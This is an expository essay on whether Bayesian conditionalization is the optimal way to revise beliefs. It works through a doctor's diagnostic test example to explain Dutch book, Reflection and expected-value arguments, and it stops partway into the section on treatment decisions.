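# Is Bayesian updating the best way to revise beliefs? The sure-loss, expected-value and dominance arguments and their limits

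## What Bayesian updating is and what could make it the best policy

Bayesian updating, which philosophers also call conditionalization, is a rule for changing degrees of belief when new evidence arrives. After learning a proposition E, someone who follows the rule adopts the degrees of belief they previously had conditional on E. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, quotes an early statement of the rule by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, published in 1931, and notes its use today in statistics, economics, robotics and cognitive science. Whether any other rule could do better depends on what "better" means and on how evidence reaches the person updating.

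### Credences, conditional credences and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that a person's credences at any one time should obey the axioms of probability. *Understanding Conditionalization* (Meacham 2015) lists three axioms. No credence is negative. A trivially true proposition has credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

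Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a patient is ill (H) and is waiting for a test that will come back positive (E) or negative (not-E). The doctor's credences in the four possible combinations are these:

| | Positive (E) | Negative (not-E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill (H) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Not ill (not-H) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals follow from the third axiom. Before the test, then, the doctor has credence 0.4 that the patient is ill.

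The doctor also has conditional credences, which describe how likely illness is on the supposition that the test is positive, or that it is negative. The ratio formula defines them, for any E with credence above zero:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

For a positive result this gives 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and for a negative one 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The doctor has both numbers before the test comes back. A doctor who conditionalizes then adopts 0.6 as their credence in illness if the result is positive, and 0.2 if it is negative. The credence before the evidence is called the prior, and the credence after it is called the posterior. The prior of 0.4 is the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how likely the doctor thinks each result is.

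The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an equivalent method that works directly on the table. After a positive result, the doctor sets the two "negative" cells to zero and multiplies the remaining cells by a common factor until they sum to 1. Here the factor is 2, so 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4. The doctor remains one and a half times as confident in "ill and positive" as in "not ill and positive". The rationale for using a common factor is that E is true in both cells, so it gives no reason to favor either.

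In practice a doctor rarely starts from a complete table. More often the available facts are how common the disease is and how the test behaves in ill and in healthy people, and Bayes' theorem gets from these to the number that matters:

P(H | E) = P(H) P(E | H) / [P(H) P(E | H) + P(not-H) P(E | not-H)]

In the example, the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients who test positive, is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Its false positive rate is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. The theorem gives (0.4 × 0.75) / (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) also has a quicker version, in which the prior odds of illness are multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate. Here, prior odds of 2 to 3 multiplied by 2.25 give odds of 3 to 2, again a credence of 0.6.

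Bayes' theorem relates a person's credences at one time and follows from the axioms and the ratio formula, whereas conditionalization is a rule that relates credences at two times, and the axioms don't require it. Suppose the doctor sees a positive result and moves to credence 0.8 in illness and 0.2 in health. The doctor's credences satisfy the axioms both before and after the move, so it takes a further argument to show what, if anything, is wrong with it.

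### Planning to update and actually updating

Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, distinguishes several norms that are all called conditionalization. One concerns the updating plan a doctor can adopt before the test, which assigns a posterior to each possible result. This norm requires the plan "0.6 if positive, 0.2 if negative". Another requires the doctor to actually move to 0.6 when the positive result arrives. A doctor can satisfy either norm without the other, by planning well and then panicking at the result, or by moving to 0.6 without a plan. The remaining norm concerns dispositions, meaning how the doctor would respond to each result, whether or not the doctor has ever thought about it.

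The difference matters because most of the well-known arguments are about plans. In *Just as Planned*, Zendejas Medina makes this point about two of the most influential, David Lewis's betting argument and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's accuracy argument. Even if a plan is the best one to make in the morning, it does not follow that the doctor must stick to it in the afternoon.

Some philosophers doubt that "plan" is the right word for conditionalization. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that people naturally judge a plan by the results they expect from carrying it out, and that conditionalization can look like a bad plan by this standard. In one example, a friend at a pet shop is choosing among a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. The friend likes you to be right and will buy whichever pet you believe it to be, tossing a coin if you have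 no view. You learn that the pet is a salamander. Conditionalizing gives credence 0.5 that it is red, which seems sensible. But if you carried out a plan to become certain that it is red, your friend would buy the red one and your belief would be perfectly accurate. Horowitz takes that certainty to be irrational and concludes that conditionalization is a good disposition to have but a poor plan to make. The example depends on beliefs that influence the facts they are about, so this objection does not apply where there is no such influence, as with a doctor's credence that a patient is ill.

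The rule also raises a practical worry, since nobody can revise every credence the instant a result comes in. Meacham considers versions of the rule that allow for delay and finds that they become hopelessly complicated when more evidence arrives in the meantime. He prefers to read conditionalization as a description of ideal performance, like a description of perfect tournament chess. Players can approach the ideal by degrees, and the fact that they all fall short is no objection to it.

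### Wide and narrow scope

Suppose the doctor has the prior in the table but plans to adopt a probability of 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. Something has to change, and there are two ways to interpret what that is.

On the narrow-scope reading, the norm has the form "if A, then you ought to do C", so given this prior, the doctor ought to plan on 0.6. On the wide-scope reading, it has the form "you ought to make it the case that if A, then C", so the doctor ought not to combine this prior with this plan, but can change either one. For instance, the doctor could keep the plan and move to a prior that fits it, such as 0.4 for ill and positive, 0.1 for not ill and positive, 0.1 for ill and negative, and 0.4 for not ill and negative.

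Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, connect the two readings with two kinds of criticism. Someone who breaches the wide-scope norm has an inconsistency between parts of their outlook, whereas someone who breaches the narrow-scope norm responds unreasonably to the outlook they already have. Both norms could be correct, but an argument for the wide-scope norm does not automatically establish the narrow-scope one. Their example is someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. This person would certainly have been richer if they had done nothing all day, but it was not irrational to sell the tickets after changing their mind.

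Critics object that wide-scope norms treat changing the prior to fit a stray plan the same as correcting the plan, although changing the prior seems worse. Meacham replies that this objection no longer applies once the prior and the evidence both lie in the past. If nobody can be obliged to change the past, only the posterior can be adjusted, so the wide and narrow norms require the same thing. That reply does not help at the planning stage, when the doctor can still revise both the prior and the plan. But narrow-scope norms have their own problem, both at that stage and later, because they bind people to bad priors. Meacham imagines someone whose credences don't match what they believe about the objective chances, and who then receives new evidence. Conditionalizing on it would produce credences that still don't match, so this person can either conditionalize or bring their credences into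 line with the chances, but not both. The narrow norm requires them to conditionalize anyway, while the wide norm does not, which seems the better verdict.

### The standard learning set-up

The arguments for conditionalization assume an idealized kind of learning. The doctor knows in advance which pieces of evidence might arrive. These form an evidence partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true and the doctor will learn that one. "Positive" and "negative" form a partition if the laboratory always returns one or the other. If it sometimes returns "inconclusive", the partition needs a third member. The evidence must also be everything the doctor learns in the interval. If the nurse delivering the result has seen the patient's other scans and looks worried, the doctor has learned more than "positive".

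Updating makes the doctor certain of the evidence E, since the ratio formula gives P(E | E) = 1. The evidence must also be true. A false positive meets this condition, because E is the proposition that the test came back positive, which can be true of a healthy patient. The condition fails if a nurse reads out another patient's result. Rescorla regards this condition as a serious restriction, since scientists routinely conditionalize on instrument readings that might be wrong.

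Finally, the doctor forgets nothing. Conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1, so a person who follows the rule never loses a certainty. People who forget things cannot meet this requirement, and it is not obvious that they should try to.

Lewis thought that evidence always comes from a partition and that one always learns it with certainty. Several later writers deny one or the other. Pettigrew notes that nearly everyone can accept that both conditions hold in some situations, such as stepping on digital scales, checking a bank balance or counting the spots on a ladybird. He also points out a usually unstated assumption that the plan names a single posterior for each piece of evidence, rather than allowing several or picking one at random.

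### Three senses of "optimal"

Within this set-up, philosophers have claimed that conditionalization is optimal in three senses.

The first is immunity to certain loss. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to you when offered, that together lose you money whatever happens. Lewis argued that anyone who plans to update in a non-Bayesian way is vulnerable to a Dutch book.

A plan can also be best in the sense that it has the highest expected value by your own prior. To find a plan's expected value, the doctor scores how well it would turn out in each of the four cells of the table, multiplies each score by the prior credence in that cell, and adds the results. The value might be practical, such as the benefit of the treatments the doctor would then choose, or it might be the accuracy of the resulting credences.

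In the third sense, a policy is optimal if it is undominated. This sense applies to a strategy, meaning a prior together with an updating plan. A strategy is dominated if the same alternative does better in every possible state of the world. With hindsight, some alternative always does better. Certainty of illness does better than the doctor's 0.6 if the patient is ill, and certainty of health does better if the patient is well. Neither does better in both cases, so neither dominates it. Theorems about accuracy show which strategies are undominated.

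Unlike sure loss and dominance, expected value depends on the prior used to weight the possible outcomes. Pettigrew and Briggs compare a plan with low expected value to a lottery ticket, which may be a poor purchase but involves no inconsistency and might win. A plan that guarantees a loss, or that is dominated by another plan, has that defect however the world turns out.

None of this shows that the prior is right. Suppose a second doctor trusts the same test but thinks that only one patient in a hundred has the disease. On a positive result, this doctor moves from 0.01 to about 0.022, while the first moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Both have conditionalized correctly, but at least one of them is badly wrong about how common the disease is. Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond the probability axioms and similar coherence requirements constrains the choice of prior, and the senses of "optimal"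 above don't settle that dispute.

### Scoring the accuracy of a credence

Comparing the accuracy of two sets of credences requires an inaccuracy score, which measures how far credences are from the truth. The most common is the Brier score, which treats truth as 1 and falsehood as 0 and squares the distance between the credence and that value. A credence x that the patient is ill scores (1 − x)² if the patient is ill and x² if not, and lower is better. The score for a whole set of credences is the sum of these squares over all the propositions in question. Some works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), put a minus sign in front so that higher is better, but this makes no substantive difference.

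Squaring may look arbitrary, but it has a useful consequence. Before the test, the doctor has credence 0.4 in illness and can ask how inaccurate any credence x is likely to be:

expected score of x = 0.4 (1 − x)² + 0.6 x² = 0.24 + (x − 0.4)²

The doctor's own credence of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and 0.28 for a credence of 0.2. Every credence other than 0.4 has a higher expected score. A score is strictly proper if, for every probability function, the expected inaccuracy calculated from that function is lower for the function itself than for any alternative.

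Plain distance fails the test. If the score were 1 − x for an ill patient and x for a healthy one, the doctor, who thinks the patient has a 40% chance of being ill, would expect a score of 0.4 + 0.2x. This is lowest when x is 0, so the doctor would expect to do best with a credence of 0 instead of 0.4.

The accuracy arguments rely on strict propriety, and the philosopher James Joyce argued in 2009 that a good score must have it. Under any other score, some probability function would rate an alternative at least as highly as itself, and a person with those credences could switch without any new evidence. Joyce also held that every probability function is the uniquely rational response to some body of evidence, which would rule out such switching. Alan Hájek has criticized the argument and Pettigrew has defended it.

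Ben Levinstein has raised a different difficulty, which is that accuracy may matter more in some outcomes than in others. Suppose accuracy about the illness matters twice as much if the patient is ill. The expected score becomes 0.8 (1 − x)² + 0.6 x², which is lowest when the credence x is about 0.57. The doctor, whose credence is 0.4, would no longer expect that credence to score best, so the weighted score is not strictly proper.

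## The betting argument: how failing to conditionalize leads to certain loss

The betting argument treats your credence in a claim as the price you consider fair for a bet on it. If your credence in H is 0.4, you consider 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true and nothing otherwise, and you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this link to argue that credences at any one time should satisfy the probability axioms. David Lewis later used it to argue for conditionalization.

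### Bets placed at one time

Suppose a doctor has credence 0.4 that a patient is ill and 0.7 that the patient is not ill. A bookie can sell the doctor a ticket on illness for 0.4 and a ticket on health for 0.7. Exactly one of them will pay 1, so the doctor spends 1.1 to get 1 back. These two bets are a Dutch book, and the loss of 0.1 is the amount by which the two credences' sum exceeds 1. If the credences added up to less than 1, the bookie would buy the tickets from the doctor instead.

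The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe of this kind for each axiom. For example, a customer might have less credence in "A or B" than the sum of their credences in A and in B, although A and B can't both be true. The bookie then sells them a ticket on A and a ticket on B, and buys from them a ticket on "A or B". The payouts cancel in every case, so the customer loses the difference in price, even though each ticket is fair by their own credences.

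Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that if your credences satisfy the axioms, no finite set of bets at your own prices guarantees you a loss. The argument needs this result because the possibility of a Dutch book would be no reason to obey the axioms if obeying them left you just as exposed to a sure loss.

### Lewis's argument, step by step

Lewis wrote his argument down in 1972 as a course handout, with no thought of publishing it. Paul Teller presented it in print in 1973, with acknowledgement, and the handout itself appeared much later as Lewis (1999), *Why conditionalize?*

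The argument uses two ways of making the same bet. The doctor with the prior from the earlier table has credence 0.6 in illness conditional on a positive test. Before the test, the doctor therefore considers 0.6 a fair price for a conditional bet on illness, in which the seller refunds the price if the test is negative. The doctor can make this bet by buying two tickets now, one that pays 1 if the patient is ill and the test is positive, and another that pays 0.6 as the refund if the test is negative. Or the doctor can wait for the result and, if it is positive, buy a ticket on illness at whatever price then seems fair. If the doctor plans to have credence 0.5 after a positive result, the bet costs 0.6 the first way and 0.5 the second, and a bookie can profit from the difference.

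1. Before the test, the bookie sells the doctor the two ordinary tickets. The ticket on "ill and positive" costs 0.3, which is the doctor's credence in that combination. The ticket that pays 0.6 on a negative result costs 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. The doctor pays 0.6 in all.
2. Both parties wait for the result.
3. If the result is positive, the bookie buys from the doctor a ticket that pays 1 if the patient is ill. The doctor now has credence 0.5 in illness, so 0.5 is an acceptable price.

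After a negative result, the doctor collects 0.6 and breaks even. After a positive result, the doctor's remaining ticket pays 1 if the patient is ill, but the doctor owes the bookie 1 in that case. The doctor has paid 0.6 and received 0.5, so loses 0.1 whether or not the patient is ill.

Lewis stopped there, having shown a risk of loss with no chance of gain. Later presentations add a side bet so that the loss occurs in every case. Here, the bookie also charges the doctor the fair price of 0.05 for a ticket that pays 0.1 if the test is positive.

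| Doctor's gain or loss | Ill, positive | Not ill, positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tickets bought before the test for 0.6 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Ticket on illness sold for 0.5 after a positive result | −0.50 | +0.50 | no bet |
| Side bet bought for 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The certain loss equals the gap between the conditional credence and the planned posterior, multiplied by the credence that the evidence will arrive. Here that is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. If the planned posterior is too high, the bookie reverses every bet. A doctor who plans to adopt a credence of 0.8 after a positive result would lose 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, whatever the result.

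The argument assumes, as is standard, that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition and that the doctor is never wrong about which one they have received. Philosophers have since adapted the bets to cases where one of these assumptions fails, which later sections discuss. Lewis also assumed that anyone who finds several bets acceptable separately will accept them together.

### Why it has to be your total evidence

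Lewis published the handout partly because some readers of Teller's version could not see why you have to update on exactly what you have learned. His explanation depends on what the bookie can know.

Suppose the laboratory distinguishes strong positives from weak ones but reports only "positive". A bookie who sees the laboratory's notes could make money from a doctor who doesn't know how strong the result was. The bookie would profit by knowing more than the doctor, so this is no criticism of the doctor's plan.

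Now suppose that the nurse who delivers the result looks either worried or calm, and that the two looks are equally likely given a positive result. The doctor's prior credence in illness is 0.7 given a positive result and a worried nurse, and 0.5 given a positive result and a calm one. The doctor may respond differently to each look, so a positive result no longer fixes a single posterior for the bookie to bet against, and the bookie has to consider the two cases separately. The doctor is safe from a sure loss after moving to 0.7 if the nurse looks worried and 0.5 if the nurse looks calm. But if the doctor ignores the nurse and moves to 0.6 either way, a bookie who also saw the nurse can exploit this.

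### Conditionalizers are safe

As Rescorla notes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Brian Skyrms proved the converse of Lewis's result in 1987. If your prior satisfies the probability axioms and you conditionalize on whichever member of the partition you learn, no bookie who learns what you learn can guarantee you a loss.

The patient example shows why. Suppose the doctor conditionalizes and accepts a bet after a positive result. The bet has an expected value of at least zero by the doctor's new credences. Those are just the prior credences for the two "positive" cells, scaled up by a common factor, so committing in advance to take the bet after a positive result also has an expected value of at least zero by the prior. Every bet the doctor accepts before the test has an expected value of at least zero by the prior too. The whole package therefore does as well, so it cannot lose money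 in every cell. A doctor who plans on 0.5 lacks this guarantee, because a sale at 0.5 that will look fair in the afternoon has a negative expected value by the prior.

### From losing money to being irrational

Few people ever meet a bookie who knows their credences, and anyone who does can decline to bet. The argument can also be reversed. A doctor who plans on 0.5 could sell the two tickets for 0.6 before the test and buy a ticket on illness for 0.5 after a positive result, gaining 0.1 with no risk of loss. Alan Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a "Czech book". If exposure to certain losses counted against a plan, exposure to certain gains would seem to count in its favor. Hájek's solution is to let people accept bets they regard as favorable as well as those they regard as exactly fair. People with coherent credences would then also accept a guaranteed gain if offered one,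 so incoherence would still have a special disadvantage but no special advantage.

Lewis thought a Dutch book shows that you hold two conflicting opinions about what a single transaction is worth, which is a mistake even if nobody bets against you. The doctor makes this mistake by valuing the same conditional bet at 0.6 when it comes as a pair of tickets and at 0.5 when it comes as a plan to wait and see.

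Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, agrees that the loss is only a symptom but objects to locating the fault in how people value bets. If a being with beliefs but no preferences were more confident in P than in "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it had no preferences to be inconsistent. Christensen proposes that a credence "sanctions" certain odds as fair, in the sense of justifying them. A person with credence 2/3 may have good reasons to refuse a bet at 2 to 1, such as a dislike of risk, but should still see the odds as fair, other things being equal. If one set of beliefs sanctions odds that together guarantee a loss, the beliefs themselves are defective.

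Extending this reading to updating takes care, because people can be disposed to change their minds in ways they don't endorse. Christensen imagines that if he learned a friend was trying to quit smoking, emotion alone would make him feel sure that the friend would succeed. Knowing this about himself gives him no reason to bet on the friend now. He thinks a person sanctions a bet only if they regard the planned credence as the reasonable response to the evidence.

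His main example is a department dinner. He has credence 0.5 that the dinner will be at a Thai restaurant and credence 0.9 that he will enjoy it if so, but his rule is to adopt a credence of only 0.8 that he will enjoy it once he learns that it is at the Thai restaurant. With bets of up to 90 dollars, Lewis's method costs him 5 dollars whatever happens. But if he endorses 0.8 as the reasonable response, he should already regard 0.8 as a fair price for a bet on enjoyment that is conditional on the dinner being Thai, while his conditional credence makes 0.9 the fair price for the same bet. The bookie can therefore place every bet before dinner instead of waiting.

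This version no longer relies on later credences or assumes that he will find out about the restaurant if and only if they go there. However, it depends on a link between endorsing a future credence and regarding a conditional bet as fair now, which Christensen claims is only somewhat plausible. Anyone who doubts that conditional credences should determine how we respond to evidence could also doubt this link.

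### The person with no plan

Lewis's bookie has to know in advance whether the doctor's posterior will be too high or too low, because that determines whether to sell or buy bets before the test. Lewis's student D. Kaplan and the philosopher Gilbert Harman both pointed this out to him at the time. If the doctor has no idea whether the posterior will be 0.5 or 0.7, only a bookie who knows more about it than the doctor does could be sure of a profit.

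Simply giving the bookie that information would not help. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) gives the example of a woman whose credence that rain will cancel the cricket is 0.5 at breakfast and 0.75 at lunchtime, after dark clouds have gathered. A bookie who foresaw the change could buy a ticket on cancellation from her for 0.5 in the morning and sell her one for 0.75 at lunch, for a certain profit of 0.25. She has done nothing wrong, and if books like this showed irrationality, anyone who ever changed their mind would be irrational.

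Bas van Fraassen used this point to argue that rationality does not require conditionalization. According to Maher's *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), van Fraassen thought that a rational person might respond to new evidence by deliberating, without being able to predict the result. Such a person can depart from conditionalization without allowing the bookie to guarantee them a loss.

Lewis granted that the bookie has no safe strategy in this situation, but replied that someone who cannot tell how a given experience would change their beliefs is irrational in a different way. This may be right for the idealized being he had in mind, who has no conceptual discoveries left to make, but it is much less plausible for people. Maher mentions someone who has no idea what the square root of 289 is but expects to settle on a number after thinking about it. This person can't say in advance which number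 it will be, and it would be odd to criticize them for that. Lewis himself allowed that ordinary people should sometimes shift credence to a hypothesis that had not occurred to them before, even though this is not conditionalizing. His argument therefore applies to people who have a plan or can at least predict their responses, but not to those who are still working out what they think.

### The same bets seem to prove too much

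In 1984 van Fraassen used bets like Lewis's to defend a principle that he called Reflection. It says that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. The version that the bets target is:

P(H | my later credence in H will be r) = r

A doctor who expects to conditionalize satisfies Reflection, since the prior of 0.4 is the average of the two possible posteriors. The bookie can exploit someone who violates Reflection by following Lewis's recipe with "my later credence in H will be r" in place of E.

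But some violations of Reflection look entirely sensible. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses an example from Christensen (1991) in which a drug called LSQ gives people credence 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody will slip you LSQ tonight. Your credence that you can fly, given that you take it, is, say, 0.01, since the drug affects your beliefs and not your arms. Reflection requires this conditional credence to be 0.99.

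The bookie first buys from you, for 0.01, a ticket that pays 1 if you can fly, with the sale cancelled if you don't take the drug. The bookie also sells you, for 0.49, a ticket that pays 0.98 if you take the drug. If you take it, the bookie then sells you a ticket that pays 1 if you can fly for 0.99, which you will then think is a fair price. You lose 0.49 whatever happens. But you can avoid this Dutch book only by expecting the drug not to change your beliefs, or by treating a drugged conviction that you can fly as excellent evidence that you can.

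Philosophers have found many such cases. In Maher's, someone is sure that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks they will think they can. In Briggs's, a prospective student is considering a university where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. The student expects to become confident that God exists while studying there, but this expectation is not evidence that God exists.

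Maher also derives strange advice from Reflection. You can bet on the toss of a fair coin, winning 1 dollar if you are right and losing 2 dollars if you are wrong, so you should decline. A free, harmless drug would make you certain of heads or certain of tails, with equal probability. If you satisfy Reflection, you must now expect that certainty to be correct, so you should take the drug and bet to win the dollar. But betting this way is no better than guessing, and it loses half a dollar on average.

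Some of the supposed counterexamples to Reflection are weaker. In one, a scientist at a small university has strong evidence for an exciting hypothesis but knows that scientists in that position usually come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should follow Reflection and be less confident now, though it can seem right to hold firm until the contrary evidence arrives. If you expect to receive accurate evidence and respond to it properly, then expecting to lose confidence is already a reason to be less confident.

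Van Fraassen's defense of Reflection compared a credence to a promise. Someone who says "even if I promise to marry you, I might not do it" undermines their integrity, and he thought the same was true of someone who would not stand behind their future credences. Maher replies that a better comparison is with someone who says "if I ever decide to marry you, I will be making a mistake". This person doesn't now endorse the commitment they might make, but they aren't threatening to break it. Van Fraassen (1995) returned, this time without Dutch books, to cases like that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgment.

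If Reflection is false, the argument for it must be flawed, and Lewis's argument may have the same flaw. Philosophers have either rejected both arguments or looked for a relevant difference between them.

### Refusing the first bet

Maher rejects both because someone who can predict their own later choices will see the loss coming. The doctor who plans on 0.5 knows before the test that buying the two tickets will lead to selling a ticket on illness at a bad price if the result is positive. With that sale included, the tickets are a bad deal, so the doctor declines them. Lewis considers the first bets on their own, but the doctor should count the later sale as a cost, like a tax on winnings. If the doctor isn't sure that the later offer will come, accepting the tickets may be reasonable, but then the loss isn't certain.

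This defense works only if refusing the tickets prevents the later offer. Suppose that after a positive result the bookie will offer to buy a ticket on illness for 0.5, whatever the doctor did beforehand. The doctor then faces the bad sale either way, and the two tickets, at a fair price, don't change its expected cost. Looking ahead therefore gives the doctor no reason to refuse the tickets, and accepting them completes Lewis's book. The defense also doesn't answer Lewis's own interpretation, since a doctor who has to refuse bets in the morning for fear of how they will bet in the afternoon seems to have two opinions about the same bet.

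Maher distinguishes between expecting a change of credence that violates Reflection, which can be rational, and choosing to bring one about, which usually isn't rational unless the change has other benefits. For example, you might be 90% sure that a magician called Persi knows how a coin will land, but also know that he is so persuasive that you would believe him completely. With the coin bet above, talking to him has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, while avoiding him is worth nothing. So it is rational to talk to him, even though you will end up more confident than conditionalization allows. When there are no such complications, Maher argues for conditionalizing on the basis of expected utility instead of Dutch books.

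### One person or two

Christensen responded in 1991 that a person's beliefs at different times don't have to cohere. Suppose one doctor has credence 0.6 that a patient is ill and a colleague has credence 0.5. A bookie can sell a ticket on illness to the first doctor for 0.6 and buy one from the colleague for 0.5, and the two doctors together will certainly lose 0.1. This does not make either of them irrational, because reasonable people can disagree. Christensen sees no more reason to call a single doctor irrational for having credence 0.6 on one day and 0.5 on another.

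Briggs replies that a person needs some coherence over time to reason and make plans, and that someone who manages their beliefs well will agree with their past self more than two strangers agree with each other. Changing your mind must be possible, but that doesn't justify a policy of changing it in ways that make no sense to you now. This reply seems right about policies, but it is less effective against someone who never had a policy and simply comes to think differently. The comparison with two people is still persuasive in that case.

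### Looking for a difference between the two arguments

Briggs accepts Lewis's argument but rejects van Fraassen's, on the grounds that a Dutch book can expose either incoherence or self-doubt, the suspicion that you are or will be incoherent. Someone who believes both A and not-A is bound to be wrong about A, but someone who merely believes that they have contradictory beliefs may have good evidence for this, and that belief is not itself contradictory.

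Briggs tells the two apart by asking how the bets a person actually makes would turn out in other possible situations, including ones where the person's credences are different. Suppose nobody actually gives you LSQ. You have made only the first two bets, and you lose 0.49. In a situation where you do take the drug and can't fly, those same two bets would make you 0.5. Because you would come out ahead in that situation, the book reveals only self-doubt. For the doctor, Briggs assumes with Lewis that the evidence can't be mistaken, and so considers only situations in which the evidence received is true. The doctor's bets lose money in all of them.

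Briggs would keep a restricted principle called Qualified Reflection, which applies only if you are certain you will conditionalize on true evidence. Otherwise, you should correct your expected future credence for the error you expect in it. If Persi tells you the coin landed heads, you will be certain of it. There is a 90% chance he knows and a 5% chance he guesses correctly, so the expected error is 0.05, and your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should be 0.95.

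In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Mahtani (2012) objects that Briggs's test gives the wrong result for people who know their own credences. Suppose you will be able to tell tomorrow exactly what your credence is, perhaps because someone will offer you a bet and your answer will reveal it. Your credence is then part of your evidence, so the test considers only situations in which you have that credence. You lose money in all of them, so the test classes you as incoherent. But distrusting a drug is no less sensible for someone with good self-knowledge. In correspondence, Briggs accepted the result, arguing that a coherent person must be certain that they will conditionalize. Mahtani considers this far too demanding, since someone who solves a chess problem quickly but isn't completely sure they reasoned correctly is not incoherent. She concludes that the arguments for conditionalization and Reflection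 either both succeed or both fail.

In her 2015 paper, Mahtani found a way to distinguish Lewis's book from the book for Reflection. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. By analogy, she proposes that bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money under every interpretation of the claims involved. Lewis's book passes this test, since the bookie can profit from the doctor without knowing what "ill" or "positive" means. The book for Reflection fails, because it works only if "your credence in H is 0.99" really is about your credence. If "credence" meant something else, such as half of your credence, the bets would no longer guarantee a loss. Still, Mahtani doesn't go as far as endorsing Lewis's argument. It requires the bookie to know the doctor's updating rule in advance, and she leaves open whether that rule is relevant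 to the doctor's coherence.

Rescorla agrees with Mahtani's conclusion about Reflection but not her reason for it. He says people bet on propositions, not uninterpreted sentences, so how a bet would turn out if its words meant something else doesn't affect whether it guarantees a loss. He thinks van Fraassen's book fails because it requires the bookie to be infallible about your future credences. If you take LSQ and the bookie fails to notice, the final bet never happens and you end up with 0.5. Requiring the bookie to know only what you know doesn't solve the problem, because people make mistakes about their own credences too. For example, a defense attorney who is confident of a client's guilt may convince himself that he isn't confident of it.

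Lewis's original Dutch book also assumes that nobody makes a mistake, in that case about the test result, but Rescorla shows that a modified version works without this assumption. The Dutch book for Reflection can't be repaired in this way, because people who conditionalize are safe from certain loss even if they violate Reflection. Rescorla draws no conclusion about whether Lewis's argument succeeds overall. He also concedes that a Dutch book might threaten people who violate Reflection if they have perfect access to their own credences and rule out any lapse in that access, but this doesn't worry him because no such people exist. The concession is still awkward, since perfect introspection would not make it reasonable to trust LSQ.

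In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) still defends the principles that Rescorla rejects, treating coherence and updating policies as practical requirements on how people manage their opinions. He places the value of Rescorla's results on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. Part of the disagreement, then, is about whether these principles apply to people as they are or to the standards they hold themselves to.

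*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) traces the dispute to an unstated assumption about how credences lead to action. Its example is a woman with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain of it, and if it lands tails, she will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, which violates Reflection. It is puzzling that she can't infer from her continued uncertainty that the coin landed tails. One explanation is that she is unstable, and will later take seriously a possibility she now rules out, that the coin landed heads and she failed to notice. If so, a bookie can exploit her in every version of the betting set-up in the paper.

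The other explanation is that she won't know what her credence is. If she has to post prices for bets, and everyone knows her prices match her credences, she can read her credence off her own prices. Then either she corrects herself or the bookie exploits her, though she is safe if the bookie has to fix all the offers in advance. But if her actions are only a rough guide to her credences, she can keep violating Reflection, and Zollman and Dorst think nobody has yet worked out what coherence means for someone like that.

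Christensen's version of the argument, with all the bets placed at once, avoids most of these difficulties. If you are worried about LSQ, you don't endorse the credence of 0.99 that the drug would give you, so your present attitudes support only one price for the conditional bet on flying, which is 0.01. A doctor who has a conditional credence of 0.6 but regards 0.5 as the right response to a positive result is committed to two prices for the same bet on the same morning. This version doesn't require a bookie to know what the doctor thinks in the afternoon, or the doctor's earlier and later selves to agree. But it doesn't count against a doctor who endorses 0.6 before the test and then moves to 0.5 anyway when the result comes back positive.

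## The expected-value arguments: better decisions and more accurate beliefs

A doctor who responds poorly to a test result can harm a patient by making the wrong treatment decision, even though no bets are involved. Before the test, the doctor can compare updating plans by how well each is expected to turn out. Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, proved that no plan leads to decisions with a higher expected value than conditionalizing does. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that no plan leads to credences with a higher expected accuracy either. The two theorems have essentially the same proof.

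### Deciding whether to treat

Suppose treatment has a value of 4 if the patient is ill and −5 if not, while withholding it has a value of 0 either way. If the doctor's credence that the patient is ill is x, the expected value of treating is 4x − 5(1 − x), which is positive when x is above 5/9, or about 0.56. A doctor who conditionalizes will have a credence of 0.6 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, and will therefore treat only after a positive result.

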